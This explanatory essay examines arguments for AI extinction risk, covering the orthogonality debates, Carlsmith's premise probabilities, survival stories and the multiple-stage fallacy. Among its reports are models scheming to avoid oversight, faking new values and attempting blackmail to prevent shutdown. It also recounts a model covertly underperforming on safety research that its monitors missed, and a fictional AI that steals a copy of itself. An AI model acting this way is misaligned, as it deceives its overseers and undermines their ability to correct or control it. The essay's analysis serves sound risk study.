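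The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible can consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but it can only judge that by the number of paperclips that would result. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has. Häggström allows for exceptions. If a stronger AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI adopted ecosystem preservation as its goal, and promised it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips for agreeing, the first AI would change its goal because that would result in more paperclips.

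He also disputes the claim that the standard argument implies the machine cannot have moral thoughts. A superintelligent Go player could consider the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. If "better" means "wins more games of Go", it would conclude that the claim is false when both choices lead to the same number of wins. Intelligence includes the ability to reject false statements, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. A participant in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a forum thread where the authors invited criticism, similarly wrote that agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it. Another participant pointed out that people are generally intelligent and yet have goals as different as proving Fermat's last theorem and exterminating other races.

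These replies largely answer the charge that the argument is invalid, but Häggström's reply needs a further premise, that the AI's final goal stays fixed while it thinks. He concedes that this could be false, as it would be if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent will act on them once it does. Häggström doubts that all three are true, but admits that his defence is slightly circular because it assumes that stable goals are possible. He thinks this uncertainty lowers the probability of catastrophe but not to zero. Even an AI that obeyed moral truth might be bad for us. If morality required as much pleasure as possible, the AI might convert us into something that experiences pleasure more efficiently.

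Häggström's paperclip maximiser also has a much clearer goal than the systems that companies build. It knows exactly what it wants, whereas he says human goals can change because we are confused about what they are. Developers don't write a final goal into a language model, so a model may be as confused about its goals as we are about ours. One participant in the thread objected that arguments of this type typically cover only agents with an explicit goal that survives self-improvement. In reply to such points, Müller and Cannon said that if an AI does reflect on its goals, the results won't be random. Another participant answered that non-random results could still be terrible for us, for instance if reflective AI systems concluded that humans had enslaved them.

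The dispute continues. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values and calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic. It argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence has values built in from the start. Whether this applies to software is debatable. Even if it does, built-in values can still make an intelligent system dangerous to others, as a tiger is to its prey.

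The two-premise version has a plainer weakness in the word "can". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* shows how easily the orthogonality thesis can be read as two different claims, using a formulation by the researcher Stuart Armstrong. He seems to have meant that very few combinations of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, but it is natural to read him as saying that all combinations are about equally likely. The first claim is easier to defend, but we can infer little from it about how much danger we are in. If the second were true, a friendly superintelligence would be a fluke, but supporting that claim requires evidence about how people build AI.

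Participants in the forum thread found a similar problem in the premise that superintelligent AI "would" be out of control, since many people who worry about AI believe only that it could be. The authors answered that by "would" they had meant "definitely", and that the argument perhaps doesn't need so strong a claim. Their paper ends by acknowledging that they may have made a mistake, and that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people design or use it badly.

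### Gaps in the 2025 book

Two reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* found steps missing from its argument, even though a book has room for premises that a single sentence leaves out. Both reviewers take the danger seriously.

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the online magazine The Argument, lists three premises that Yudkowsky and Soares state and defend at length: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. The reviewer adds two more that the book relies on but barely defends: that nobody can build a superintelligence without long-term goals in the near term, and that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs.

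The reviewer accepts that a superintelligence could destroy us and, as a parent, compares human plans to contain one to five-year-olds plotting to steal cookies. The reviewer's doubts start with what goals it would have, and the reviewer thinks most people who disagree intelligently with the book are imagining a much better ChatGPT, which answers questions superbly and has no other goals, rather than a hostile machine that we would outwit.

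As for waiting, Yudkowsky holds that if a plane has a 50-50 chance of crashing, you ground it first and run the tests afterwards. The reviewer replies that waiting is too risky only if a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight, and considers that the weakest part of the book's argument. The reviewer still thinks nobody should be building superintelligence and doesn't call either unstated premise false, but objects to having to reconstruct half the argument.

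Kraus, in contrast, credits Yudkowsky and Soares with arguing that training a mind to succeed also trains it to want things. The two reviews are compatible. Training an AI to win at chess may well give it something like a desire to win at chess, but The Argument's reviewer was asking about desires that go beyond the task.

The three questions Kraus considers unsettled concern different premises of the full case. One is how hard alignment is, which affects the premises about control and goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to space probes, whose faults often appear only after launch, to nuclear reactors, where trouble can spread faster than people can react, and to computer security, where an adversary searches for every weakness. Kraus answers that analogies can also support the opposite view. Nuclear weapons descended from lethal explosives, whereas superintelligence would descend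 largely from fairly harmless chat assistants. Evolution, which gave humans cravings that don't serve reproduction, had no engineer who could pause it and look for problems. AI might also help with alignment research before it becomes dangerous.

To examine the premise that a misaligned AI can prevail, Kraus goes through the book's story of Sable, an AI that takes over the world, and finds that Sable's successes depend on human carelessness. Better security at the AI company might have stopped Sable from stealing a copy of itself, and better security at biological laboratories might have stopped it from starting a plague. Other AI systems could read its messages and watch for signs of malice. There might also be billions of capable AI agents by then, some of them on our side.

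The remaining question is what happens before superhuman AI arrives, which bears on the premise that nobody stops it. In the story, the world has no meaningful AI regulation, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. Kraus finds this implausible because visible harms would probably alarm people and prompt some response. Yudkowsky and Soares also assume a clean break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to kill everyone. Kraus argues that without such a break, safety methods that work on one generation could help with the next.

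A milder conclusion than "everyone dies" could still follow while all three questions are unanswered, if the bad answers are reasonably likely. Kraus agrees that even a "small" chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### From conflict to destruction

The two-premise argument in *AI Survival Stories* drew a similar objection. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne don't show how conflict would lead to destruction. They expect companies to build AI workers that pursue long-term goals and promote the welfare of some people over others, and they infer that such systems will come into significant conflict with humans. Svarc points out that nation-states also plan for the long term, favour their own citizens and fight, but this alone doesn't show that they will destroy humanity. Showing that would require a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology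 of the people in charge of them.

Svarc adds that instrumental convergence is too weak to fill the gap, because it doesn't show how much power an AI would seek. A father, for example, needs some money and influence to look after his children, but he has no reason to seek unlimited amounts of either. Svarc also thinks the evidence for the failure of alignment methods is rather weak. In one of the examples used to support that claim, a model that had learned the wrong goal asked the user a needless question before working out a sum.

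Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they are sympathetic to the general point, but that they wanted to give reasons for thinking alignment less likely to succeed, not to prove that it will fail. They also see a difference between AI and states. States keep the peace partly because each fears the damage the others could do, but humans may have no way to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They add that states might well cause an extinction-level catastrophe too over the thousands of years their argument covers.

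The point about deterrence removes one reason for an AI to hold back without giving it a reason to attack. As a possible reason, the authors suggest that a desire for self-preservation or power becomes more dangerous if people constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take the products of their labour and frustrate their goals. But this adds a premise about how humans will behave. They also cite newer evidence, including tests in which models schemed to avoid oversight, pretended to have adopted new values or attempted blackmail to prevent a shutdown.

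Their main defence is to claim less, which is reasonable, but readers can then no longer treat the second premise, that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity, as established. Readers have to decide how probable it is.

### What a writer can point to in late 2026

Aristotle distinguished signs that settle a question, such as milk as proof that a woman has given birth, from signs that only suggest an answer, such as paleness as a sign of pregnancy. Current evidence about AI only suggests an answer, because all of it comes from systems weaker than the ones the argument is about.

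The premise that companies will succeed has the best support. In the story of Sable, the AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, by the time its training ends. In reality, a proof made with AI settled it in November 2026. But AI's abilities are still uneven. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimated that its agents could complete 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, but the success rate was only 25 percent for writing the code that serves its models. A sceptic can accept all this and still agree with The Argument's reviewer, who expected systems that are superintelligent in some respects but not in general.

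Both sides of the argument about control can cite the same document. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that Anthropic's 186-page risk report, published in August 2026, treats misalignment in high-stakes settings as one of three threats. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. It agreed, as its best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. That is reassuring about models in 2026 but gives reason to worry about more capable ones. A writer arguing against the premise can also point to growing outside scrutiny. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. Such scrutiny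 makes problems harder to miss, though it doesn't amount to control.

The evidence on conflicting goals is more ambiguous. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of graded items when the work was framed as safety research, against about 16 percent when the same kind of work was framed as capabilities research, and that its monitors mostly missed this. The model hid its poor work from the people it was working for, which supports the premise. But the drop accompanied ethical doubts about the tasks, many of which the model could arguably have refused openly, and sabotaging an assignment is very different from seeking power. The result also bears on Müller and Cannon's hope that a reflective machine would be safer. OpenAI didn't find the exact cause, but if the doubts were responsible, moral scruples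 made the model harder to supervise.

The hardest premise to test is that an AI could prevail against people who resist it, and writers rely mostly on analogies with armies, animals and children. Evaluators can measure one relevant skill, hacking, although an AI that broke into computers would still have to turn that access into lasting power. Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

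The companies have begun to slow down a little by themselves, which counts against the premise that nobody will stop them. Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay shows that a company can choose to wait, but the estimate suggests that one company's waiting achieves very little.

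### A checklist for any short case

1. Write down the conclusion, including the harm and the time span. If the text gives neither, choose the mildest reading that would still matter to you.
2. Number the premises, and add the unstated ones in the weakest form that still supports the conclusion.
3. Try to imagine a world in which every premise is true and the conclusion false. If you can, a premise is missing.
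4. Replace words such as "smarter", "control", "goal" and "intelligence" with a full description, the same one each time, and see whether the premises still look true.
5. Look for a "not yet" that has become "never", a "can" that has become "will", or a "possible" that has become "likely".
6. Check that the premises can all be true of the same AI at the same time.
7. For each unstated premise, ask whether the intended readers would supply it themselves, and whether they would still accept it in writing.
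8. Find the step from having different goals to doing serious harm. If the text offers only an analogy, look for a case where the analogy fails.
9. Separate the premises that describe today's AI from those that predict what future AI will do, and ask what evidence would change your mind about each prediction.
10. If a premise fails, check whether a weaker version would still support a weaker conclusion before you dismiss the case.

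## Putting numbers on a premise list

A reader can agree that a conclusion follows from its premises and still doubt some of them. Writers often deal with such doubts by asking the reader to give each premise a probability, then multiply the probabilities to estimate how likely it is that all the premises are true.

This works only if each probability takes the earlier premises for granted. The probability that all the premises are true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second if the first is true, times the probability of the third if the first two are true, and so on. For three premises:

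P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The upright bar means "given", and ignoring it can lead to the wrong answer. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and your bus is late on 90 percent of wet days and 10 percent of dry ones, so it is late on half of all days overall. The share of days that are both wet and late is 50 percent of 90 percent, or 45 percent. Multiplying the overall rates of rain and lateness, 50 percent by 50 percent, would wrongly give 25 percent.

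### Six premises, about 5 percent

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) applied this rule to six premises about the years up to 2070. The premises concern AI systems that outdo the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people.

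| Premise, shortened | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It will be possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There will be strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power against people's wishes will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
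| This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40 percent estimates, for the third and fifth premises, lower the total most. On the third, Carlsmith thinks developers might remove much unwanted power-seeking by selecting strongly against it in training. On the fifth, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from all of humanity losing power, and that the world might respond effectively after such a shock.

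In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The report still lists the six original figures, which don't multiply to the new total, so anyone who quotes either overall estimate should give its date. A reader who now considers the first two premises settled can multiply only the other four probabilities, which gives 9.9 percent.

*The Basic Case For Doom* has a shorter calculation, with four steps at 50, 60, 30 and 70 percent that multiply to 6.3 percent. The 50 percent is the chance of superintelligence within a decade, but the post's conclusion is about the next few decades. If superintelligence were certain to arrive eventually, the same figures for the other steps would give 12.6 percent, twice the post's estimate.

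### Other people's answers to the same six premises

Twelve reviewers of the report, including philosophers and AI safety researchers, gave their own probabilities. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that employed Carlsmith, later paid a panel of superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) to judge the same premises. The table compares the answers. Some reviewers skipped a premise, and Nate Soares merged several, so the reviewers' medians include his answers only in the first and last rows.

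| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers, median | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 50% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 3% | 1% |

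The superforecasters' probabilities for the first three premises multiply to 42 percent, compared with 21 percent for Carlsmith's, but their probabilities for the last three multiply to only 0.5 percent, compared with 25 percent for his. They therefore disagree mainly about what happens after companies start using badly aligned systems. The last premise also depends partly on an ethical question, how bad it would be for humanity to lose power, and a good forecasting record is little help in answering it. Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters' estimate, partly because he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on questions decades away.

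The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2 percent, but their overall estimate was 1 percent. The reviewers' medians multiply to about 9 percent, which is higher than their median overall estimate of just under 3 percent. The median for each premise may come from a different person, so the product needn't match anyone's view. Anyone who surveys a group with a premise list should also ask for an overall estimate.

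Individual reviewers' estimates differed enormously. Soares used three steps, at 85, 95 and 95 percent, and arrived at more than 77 percent. The philosopher David Thorstad arrived at 0.00002 percent, mainly because he gave 0.1 percent to the premise that safe versions would be much harder to build and 0.5 percent to the premise that humanity would lose power.

Separate answers are useful because reviewers can agree on the total but disagree about the premises. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer both put the risk at 2 percent. Wallace thought there was only a 10 percent chance that anybody could build such systems by 2070, but a 95 percent chance of enormous damage if the first three premises held. The anonymous reviewer put the first chance at 90 percent and the second at 10 percent, expecting early warnings to prompt a response. Evidence that powerful AI was close should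 therefore have raised Wallace's total a lot and the other reviewer's very little. If Wallace had raised his first answer to 90 percent and kept the rest, his total would have risen to about 15 percent.

### Four chances to survive

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the same kind of risk from their four survival stories: technical plateau (the science proves too hard), cultural plateau (humanity bans the research), alignment (the AI's goals are safe) and oversight (people detect and disable dangerous systems).

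They compare the four stories to coins that may be weighted. Humanity tosses the coins one at a time, survives if any lands heads, and is destroyed only if all four land tails. To get P(doom), the reader subtracts each story's chance of success from 100 percent and multiplies the results. As with the six premises, each chance is conditional on the earlier results, so the figure for oversight is its chance of working in a world where powerful AI exists and alignment has failed.

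They then work out P(doom) for five imaginary readers:

| Reader | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

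For the alignment fan, the chances of failure are 90, 80, 50 and 60 percent, which multiply to 21.6 percent.

The published version contains three errors that need correcting before the calculation is reused. The table caption multiplies the chances of success instead of the chances of failure, which would give the strong optimist a P(doom) of 66 percent and the pessimist one of 0.01 percent. The text adds a hesitant pessimist, who gives each story between 5 and 25 percent, and lists the resulting P(doom) as roughly 24 to 81 percent, but the lower figure should be 32. It also describes the optimist as rating humanity's chance of survival 6,561 times higher than the pessimist does, when in fact the pessimist rates the chance of destruction 6,561 times higher than the optimist does. The optimist rates survival only about three times as likely as the pessimist does.

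Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5 percent, and that optimists have to be very confident to put it lower. For example, someone who thinks there is an 80 percent chance of one plateau or the other must also give alignment and oversight a combined chance of at least 75 percent to keep P(doom) from exceeding 5 percent. But giving each of the four stories a 53 percent chance is enough to bring P(doom) just under 5 percent, and 53 percent doesn't sound very confident. It sounds more demanding given that the paper covers thousands of years and a plateau has to last that long.

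### "Which premise do you reject?"

A writer can ask a sceptic which premise of the case for doom they reject, or which survival story they believe. The two questions can be equivalent, because every way for a premise to be false is a way to survive. A reader who answers 50 percent to everything gets a 6.25 percent chance of doom from either four premises or four survival stories.

The wording matters for readers who distrust specific claims about the future. Suppose a reader gives any such claim a 20 percent chance. If the writer lists four premises for doom, this reader's P(doom) is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16 percent. If the writer lists four survival stories, each has an 80 percent chance of failing, so the same reader's P(doom) is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent. The estimates differ because the same scepticism counts against doom in the first list and against survival in the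 second.

Cappelen and colleagues count this shift in the burden of proof as an advantage of their method, since stories of survival may be as speculative as stories of destruction. In a published reply, the philosopher Leonard Dung holds that neither side may assume its position is true just because nobody has refuted it. That seems right, because neither a sceptic's failure to name a survival story nor a campaigner's failure to defend a premise shows that the other side is correct.

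Soares wanted to reverse the calculation. He thought survival needs many things to go right, so the argument for survival should be the one with a list of requirements. If survival required four things, each with an 80 percent chance, humanity's chance of surviving would be 41 percent and P(doom) would be 59 percent. Whichever outcome has to meet all the requirements tends to look unlikely. A careful writer can put the question both ways, and a reader who gets 0.16 percent one way and 41 percent the other doesn't yet have a settled estimate.

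### Answers without the condition

Many premise lists leave out the instruction that the probability for each premise should assume the earlier ones are true. *The Basic Case For Doom* says that 50 percent on each of four steps makes one in sixteen, which is true only if each later 50 percent assumes the steps before it. Most people who see "We won't be able to align it" on a list will judge it on its own.

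The error can be large. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that AI will improve in sudden jumps, and gives each of four premises an 80 percent chance if it does and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. Asked about each premise by itself, the reader will answer 50 percent, and the four answers multiply to about 6 percent. But the reader's beliefs imply a risk of about 21 percent, which is the average of a 41 percent chance that all four premises are true if AI improves in jumps and a chance of almost zero if it doesn't. Asked instead how likely each premise is if the earlier ones are true, the reader would answer 50, 68, 76 and 79 percent, because each premise that comes true is a sign that AI is improving in jumps.

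The correction can also lower the risk estimate. Carlsmith expects smaller failures before any trillion-dollar one, and thinks they might lead to new laws, product recalls or international agreements. If they do, each disaster makes the next premise less likely, and readers who ignore the condition will overestimate the risk.

Writers can put the condition into the question. "How likely is it that powerful AI will be hard to align?" becomes "Suppose companies can build powerful AI and have strong reasons to. How likely is it that a safe version will be much harder to build than one that only looks safe?" The longer question is clumsier, and by the sixth premise the reader has to imagine a very strange world. Carlsmith concedes that even someone who knows the rule may find it hard to take the earlier premises fully into account.

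### The multiple-stage fallacy

Splitting premises can also lower the final estimate. Four premises at 80 percent each multiply to 41 percent, and eight multiply to 17 percent. If the longer list only splits each premise of the shorter one in two, the risk is the same, and a consistent reader would give each half about 89 percent, which brings the estimate back to 41 percent.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that people don't adjust enough. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who wrote in August 2015 that Donald Trump had to pass six stages to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50 percent chance at each stage, or about 2 percent overall. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the other two, but bettors on prediction markets put it at 74 percent.

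Silver's 2 percent may have been a reasonable forecast in 2015, since Trump's success surprised many people. Yudkowsky objects to the estimates for the later stages. A Trump who had already survived four stages would clearly be a stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind, so his chances at the fifth and sixth should have been much better than even. Silver surely knew that each estimate should assume Trump had survived the earlier stages, but in Yudkowsky's view, people who only imagine a surprise change their minds much less than people who live through one.

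He adds that people tend to choose probabilities near the middle, so a writer can make almost anything look unlikely by listing enough stages, and a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more. The outcome may also happen by a route that skips a stage. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the example of Trump, who won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight Silver had listed as the sixth never took place. Yudkowsky advises avoiding the method altogether.

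The blogger jefftk, one of the people Yudkowsky criticised, argues in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that this goes too far. jefftk had used a long list of stages to estimate the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future doctors revive somebody frozen after death. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". jefftk replied that all the probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained, and that there was only one plausible route from freezing to revival. jefftk had also wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would be enough to sign up, so was not a sceptic looking for a low number.

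jefftk does accept part of the criticism. It is hard to imagine the earlier stages fully, and the first version of the estimate had so many entries for "other" problems that they alone came to a 75 percent chance of failure. But businesses routinely use the method to predict how many visitors to a website will end up buying something. They estimate the share who get through each step, and jefftk says this works much better than guessing the final figure. Businesses can check their guesses against thousands of real customers, though, and nobody can do that for cryonics or AI.

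In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, readers also objected to the word "fallacy". One wrote that it is unclear whether the mistake is using stages at all or using them badly, and that the label lets a critic dismiss an estimate without finding an error in it. Another recalled that the top forecasters in a large forecasting tournament used the method all the time.

Carlsmith tried to check his estimate by shortening the list. He reduced the six premises to three, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, which multiply to 4.6 percent, close to the original 5.1. He admits that this is a weak test, because he was already used to thinking in six steps and deliberately kept his probabilities consistent. He also warns that a short list can mislead in the other direction by hiding how many things have to happen, as the single premise "AI will destroy humanity" does.

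Some of the answers to his premises are what one would expect if Yudkowsky were right. One reviewer, who was worried about the fallacy, gave six probabilities that multiply to 44 percent but put the total at 65 percent. The gap doesn't show which figure is better, since the direct estimate could be a gut feeling that the six steps should have corrected. It is still worth knowing about, and a writer can find it by asking readers for a direct estimate before they see the list. If the two figures are far apart, readers can go back and see which premise they would change.

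Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against long lists of premises with probabilities near the middle of the range. It is weaker against four carefully worded premises than against eight hasty ones. The multiplication rule itself is a theorem, so critics can't object to it.

### Routes the list leaves out

A premise list covers one route to catastrophe, so the probability it gives leaves out the others. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking AI that doesn't fit his premises exactly, such as a system somebody builds out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He makes no allowance for AI that gives the wrong people too much power, or for misaligned systems that cause an existential catastrophe without seeking power.

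A writer can fill part of the gap by adding other scenarios in which humanity is destroyed, as Dung suggests, as long as no outcome is counted twice. Suppose that power-seeking AI has a 5 percent chance of destroying humanity, and that if it doesn't, terrorists using AI have a 3 percent chance of doing so. The total is 5 percent plus 3 percent of the remaining 95, or just under 8 percent.

Survival stories have the opposite problem, because leaving one out makes doom look too likely. Dung's example is a world with many superhuman AI systems. Some or all of them have goals that conflict with ours, and some are completely outside the control of people and other AI systems. Humanity might survive because whenever one system tried to take over, the others would stop it. He compares this to why no human has destroyed humanity so far. No individual is powerful enough, and a large group would find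 it hard to agree on it. The story doesn't fit the plateaus, since the systems keep getting more powerful, or alignment, and it is at best a very unusual kind of oversight.

Dung points out that a story affects the estimate only if the reader thinks of it. Broadening the definition of oversight, or adding a fifth category for everything else, would make the list formally complete but wouldn't solve this problem. Someone who pictures engineers with a shutdown button when judging oversight won't add anything for rival AI systems, however oversight is defined. And nobody can sensibly put a number on "some other way that I haven't imagined".

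He therefore treats the survival method as an upper bound on the risk and the premise list as a lower bound, and recommends using both. If the lower bound comes out above the upper one, at least one of the estimates is wrong. This check works only if both methods cover the same harms over the same period. The results are bounds only if the individual probabilities are right. A reader who puts 90 percent on a premise that should get 30 can easily end up with a "lower bound" that is too high.

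Cappelen and colleagues agree with Dung in principle and are happy to include the rival systems as a fifth story. If their moderate optimist gave that story a 20 percent chance, P(doom) would fall from 6.25 to 5 percent. But they doubt that their four stories miss much. They compare the problem to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. Once you have listed the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, it would be strange if your friend stayed away for some other reason.

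The comparison makes their method look more reliable than it is. Most of us have seen many people miss parties and know the usual reasons, but nobody has seen how a species survives something more powerful than itself. Their list may well contain the main possibilities, but they have much less reason than the host to be confident that it does.

### Whether such numbers should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A good estimate usually rests on past cases, such as an insurer's count of house fires, or on a well-tested theory, such as the one astronomers use to calculate an asteroid's path. Neither exists for extinction by AI, so the estimate relies on personal judgement. Even an excellent forecaster's record comes from questions that were answered within a few years.

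The answers to the six premises support this objection. Soares's overall estimate is nearly four million times Thorstad's, though both considered the same report. Carlsmith's result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent when he tried low and high figures for the premises. He also found that his best guess moved between 1 and 10 percent with his mood. He suspects that detailed pictures of the future are usually wrong, and that he is too worried because most of the people he talks to about AI are worried.

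He argues that a number is still more informative than a phrase like "significant risk" and makes it easier to disagree productively. He adds that our actions often amount to bets about the future, even if nobody makes a forecast. This is the best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. A government that lets companies build whatever they like is betting that the danger is small or that it can respond in time, and one that bans the research is betting the opposite. Officials who refuse to give a number are still making the bet, but others will find it harder to challenge.

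The reply gives officials a reason to state their estimates, but it doesn't make the estimates accurate enough for a cost-benefit calculation. A law that removed a tenth of the risk would lower a 1 percent risk by 0.1 percentage points and a 40 percent risk by 4 points, so the estimated benefit varies by a factor of forty depending on whose number the government uses. Some laws would be worth passing in either case. Requiring companies to report serious accidents is fairly cheap, and the reports would show whether the early failures that Carlsmith expects are happening and whether anyone is responding to them. The case for a worldwide ban on the research depends much more on which number is right.

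## Writing the questions and answers

Readers of a question-and-answer explainer choose their own order, and many arrive with one doubt, read one answer and leave. Each answer therefore has to make sense and give its reasons without relying on the rest of the page. Readers who assign probabilities to a premise list, by contrast, have to take the premises in order, because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

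Even good writers sometimes write answers that depend on earlier ones. Question 5.1 of Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* is about switching off a superintelligence that is calculating digits of pi and has started trying to take over the world. Alexander introduces this machine in answer 4.1, and explains in an earlier part why it would be hard to contain. Readers who start at the top will follow easily, but those who jump to 5.1 will wonder why an AI calculating pi would try to take over the world. Alexander could fix this with a sentence explaining that an AI told to calculate as many digits as possible could calculate more of them if it controlled every computer in the world.

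Answers written to be read on their own have to repeat some points. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, includes in three of its thirteen sections the point that a person could simply give an AI a dangerous goal. Someone who reads only one of those three sections needs the point there, though the repetition is tedious for anyone who reads all thirteen.

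### Five explainers

Alexander wrote his FAQ in 2016 as a loose adaptation of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bengio published his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* in June 2023 and the reply to sceptics about a year later. The YouTube presenter Rob Miles started AISafety.info, also known as Stampy, an interactive FAQ written by volunteers and paid editors. The fifth explainer is the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares say they did not design the supplement to be read from end to end.

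| Explainer | Size | Order | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence FAQ* | 23 questions, about 8,000 words | From what superintelligence is to what to do about it, with follow-up questions up to four levels deep | A friendly teacher with jokes and odd examples |
| Bengio, 2023 | 22 questions, about 7,000 words | Whether superhuman AI is coming, then misuse, alignment and politics | A debate with a sceptic, whose points Bengio often grants |
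| Bengio, a year later | 13 sections, about 6,000 words | By type of sceptic | Firmer and more political |
| AISafety.info | 280 answers at its first public launch, with hundreds more in draft | The reader opens a question, then related ones | A reference work |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A page of questions and longer discussions for each chapter | Follows the book | Blunt and personal |

Few explainers publish readership figures. AISafety.info had about 20,000 unique visitors a month shortly before that launch, though some of them may have read only one answer or none.

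Alexander's FAQ has dated the most. One of its questions begins "AIs aren't as smart as rats", and Alexander largely agreed, noting that no AI could pass a first-grade reading test. An editor later added that GPT-4 had outscored most people on the bar exam. In the comments, a reader who still recommended the FAQ to laypeople wished for a newer one. Ten months later, another reader asked whether one existed yet, and whether people struggled to write it because the case was weak. A good explainer is hard to write even when the case is strong, but a neglected page can make readers suspicious.

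Bengio's first FAQ is unusual in putting a poll before the questions. Readers estimate four probabilities, assuming no relevant change in regulation:

- A: within ten years, a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI
- B: if so, somebody will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal
- C: if A is true, somebody will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned
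- D: if A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will protect us

The risk is then P(A) × (1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))) × (1 − P(D)). The middle factor is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. A reader who answers 50 percent to everything gets 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5, or about 19 percent. The formula treats B and C as independent, but they may not be, because if malicious people can use such an AI, careless people probably can too. Bengio asks readers to take the poll again at the end of the FAQ. A writer who collected both sets of answers would learn whether the FAQ had changed anyone's mind, and in which direction.

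The later reply replaces questions with headings such as "For those who think that international treaties will not work". These make it easy for readers to find their own doubts. They also group readers by opinion, and someone who is merely curious about treaties may not want to be counted as a skeptic.

The supplement lets Yudkowsky and Soares leave details out of the book, which is about 60,000 words long according to Soares's *Eliezer and I wrote a book*. But *Resources for Chapter 1* omits some basic questions, including whether machines can become smarter than humans, because the book covers them. A visitor who hasn't bought the book will probably want that answer first. The answers can also be long. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* has more than 1,000 words, including seven endorsements of the book.

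### Where to find the questions

Writers can interview people, invite questions, or collect objections from the press. Interviews are slow, but the interviewer can ask what somebody means and may hear a misunderstanding that nobody would think to write down. Bengio gathered the questions for his FAQ less formally, from conversations and debates, many of them with other AI experts. As a result, the FAQ's imagined sceptic brings up something few people outside the field would mention, "hierarchical RL", a technique for training AI to break tasks into smaller ones.

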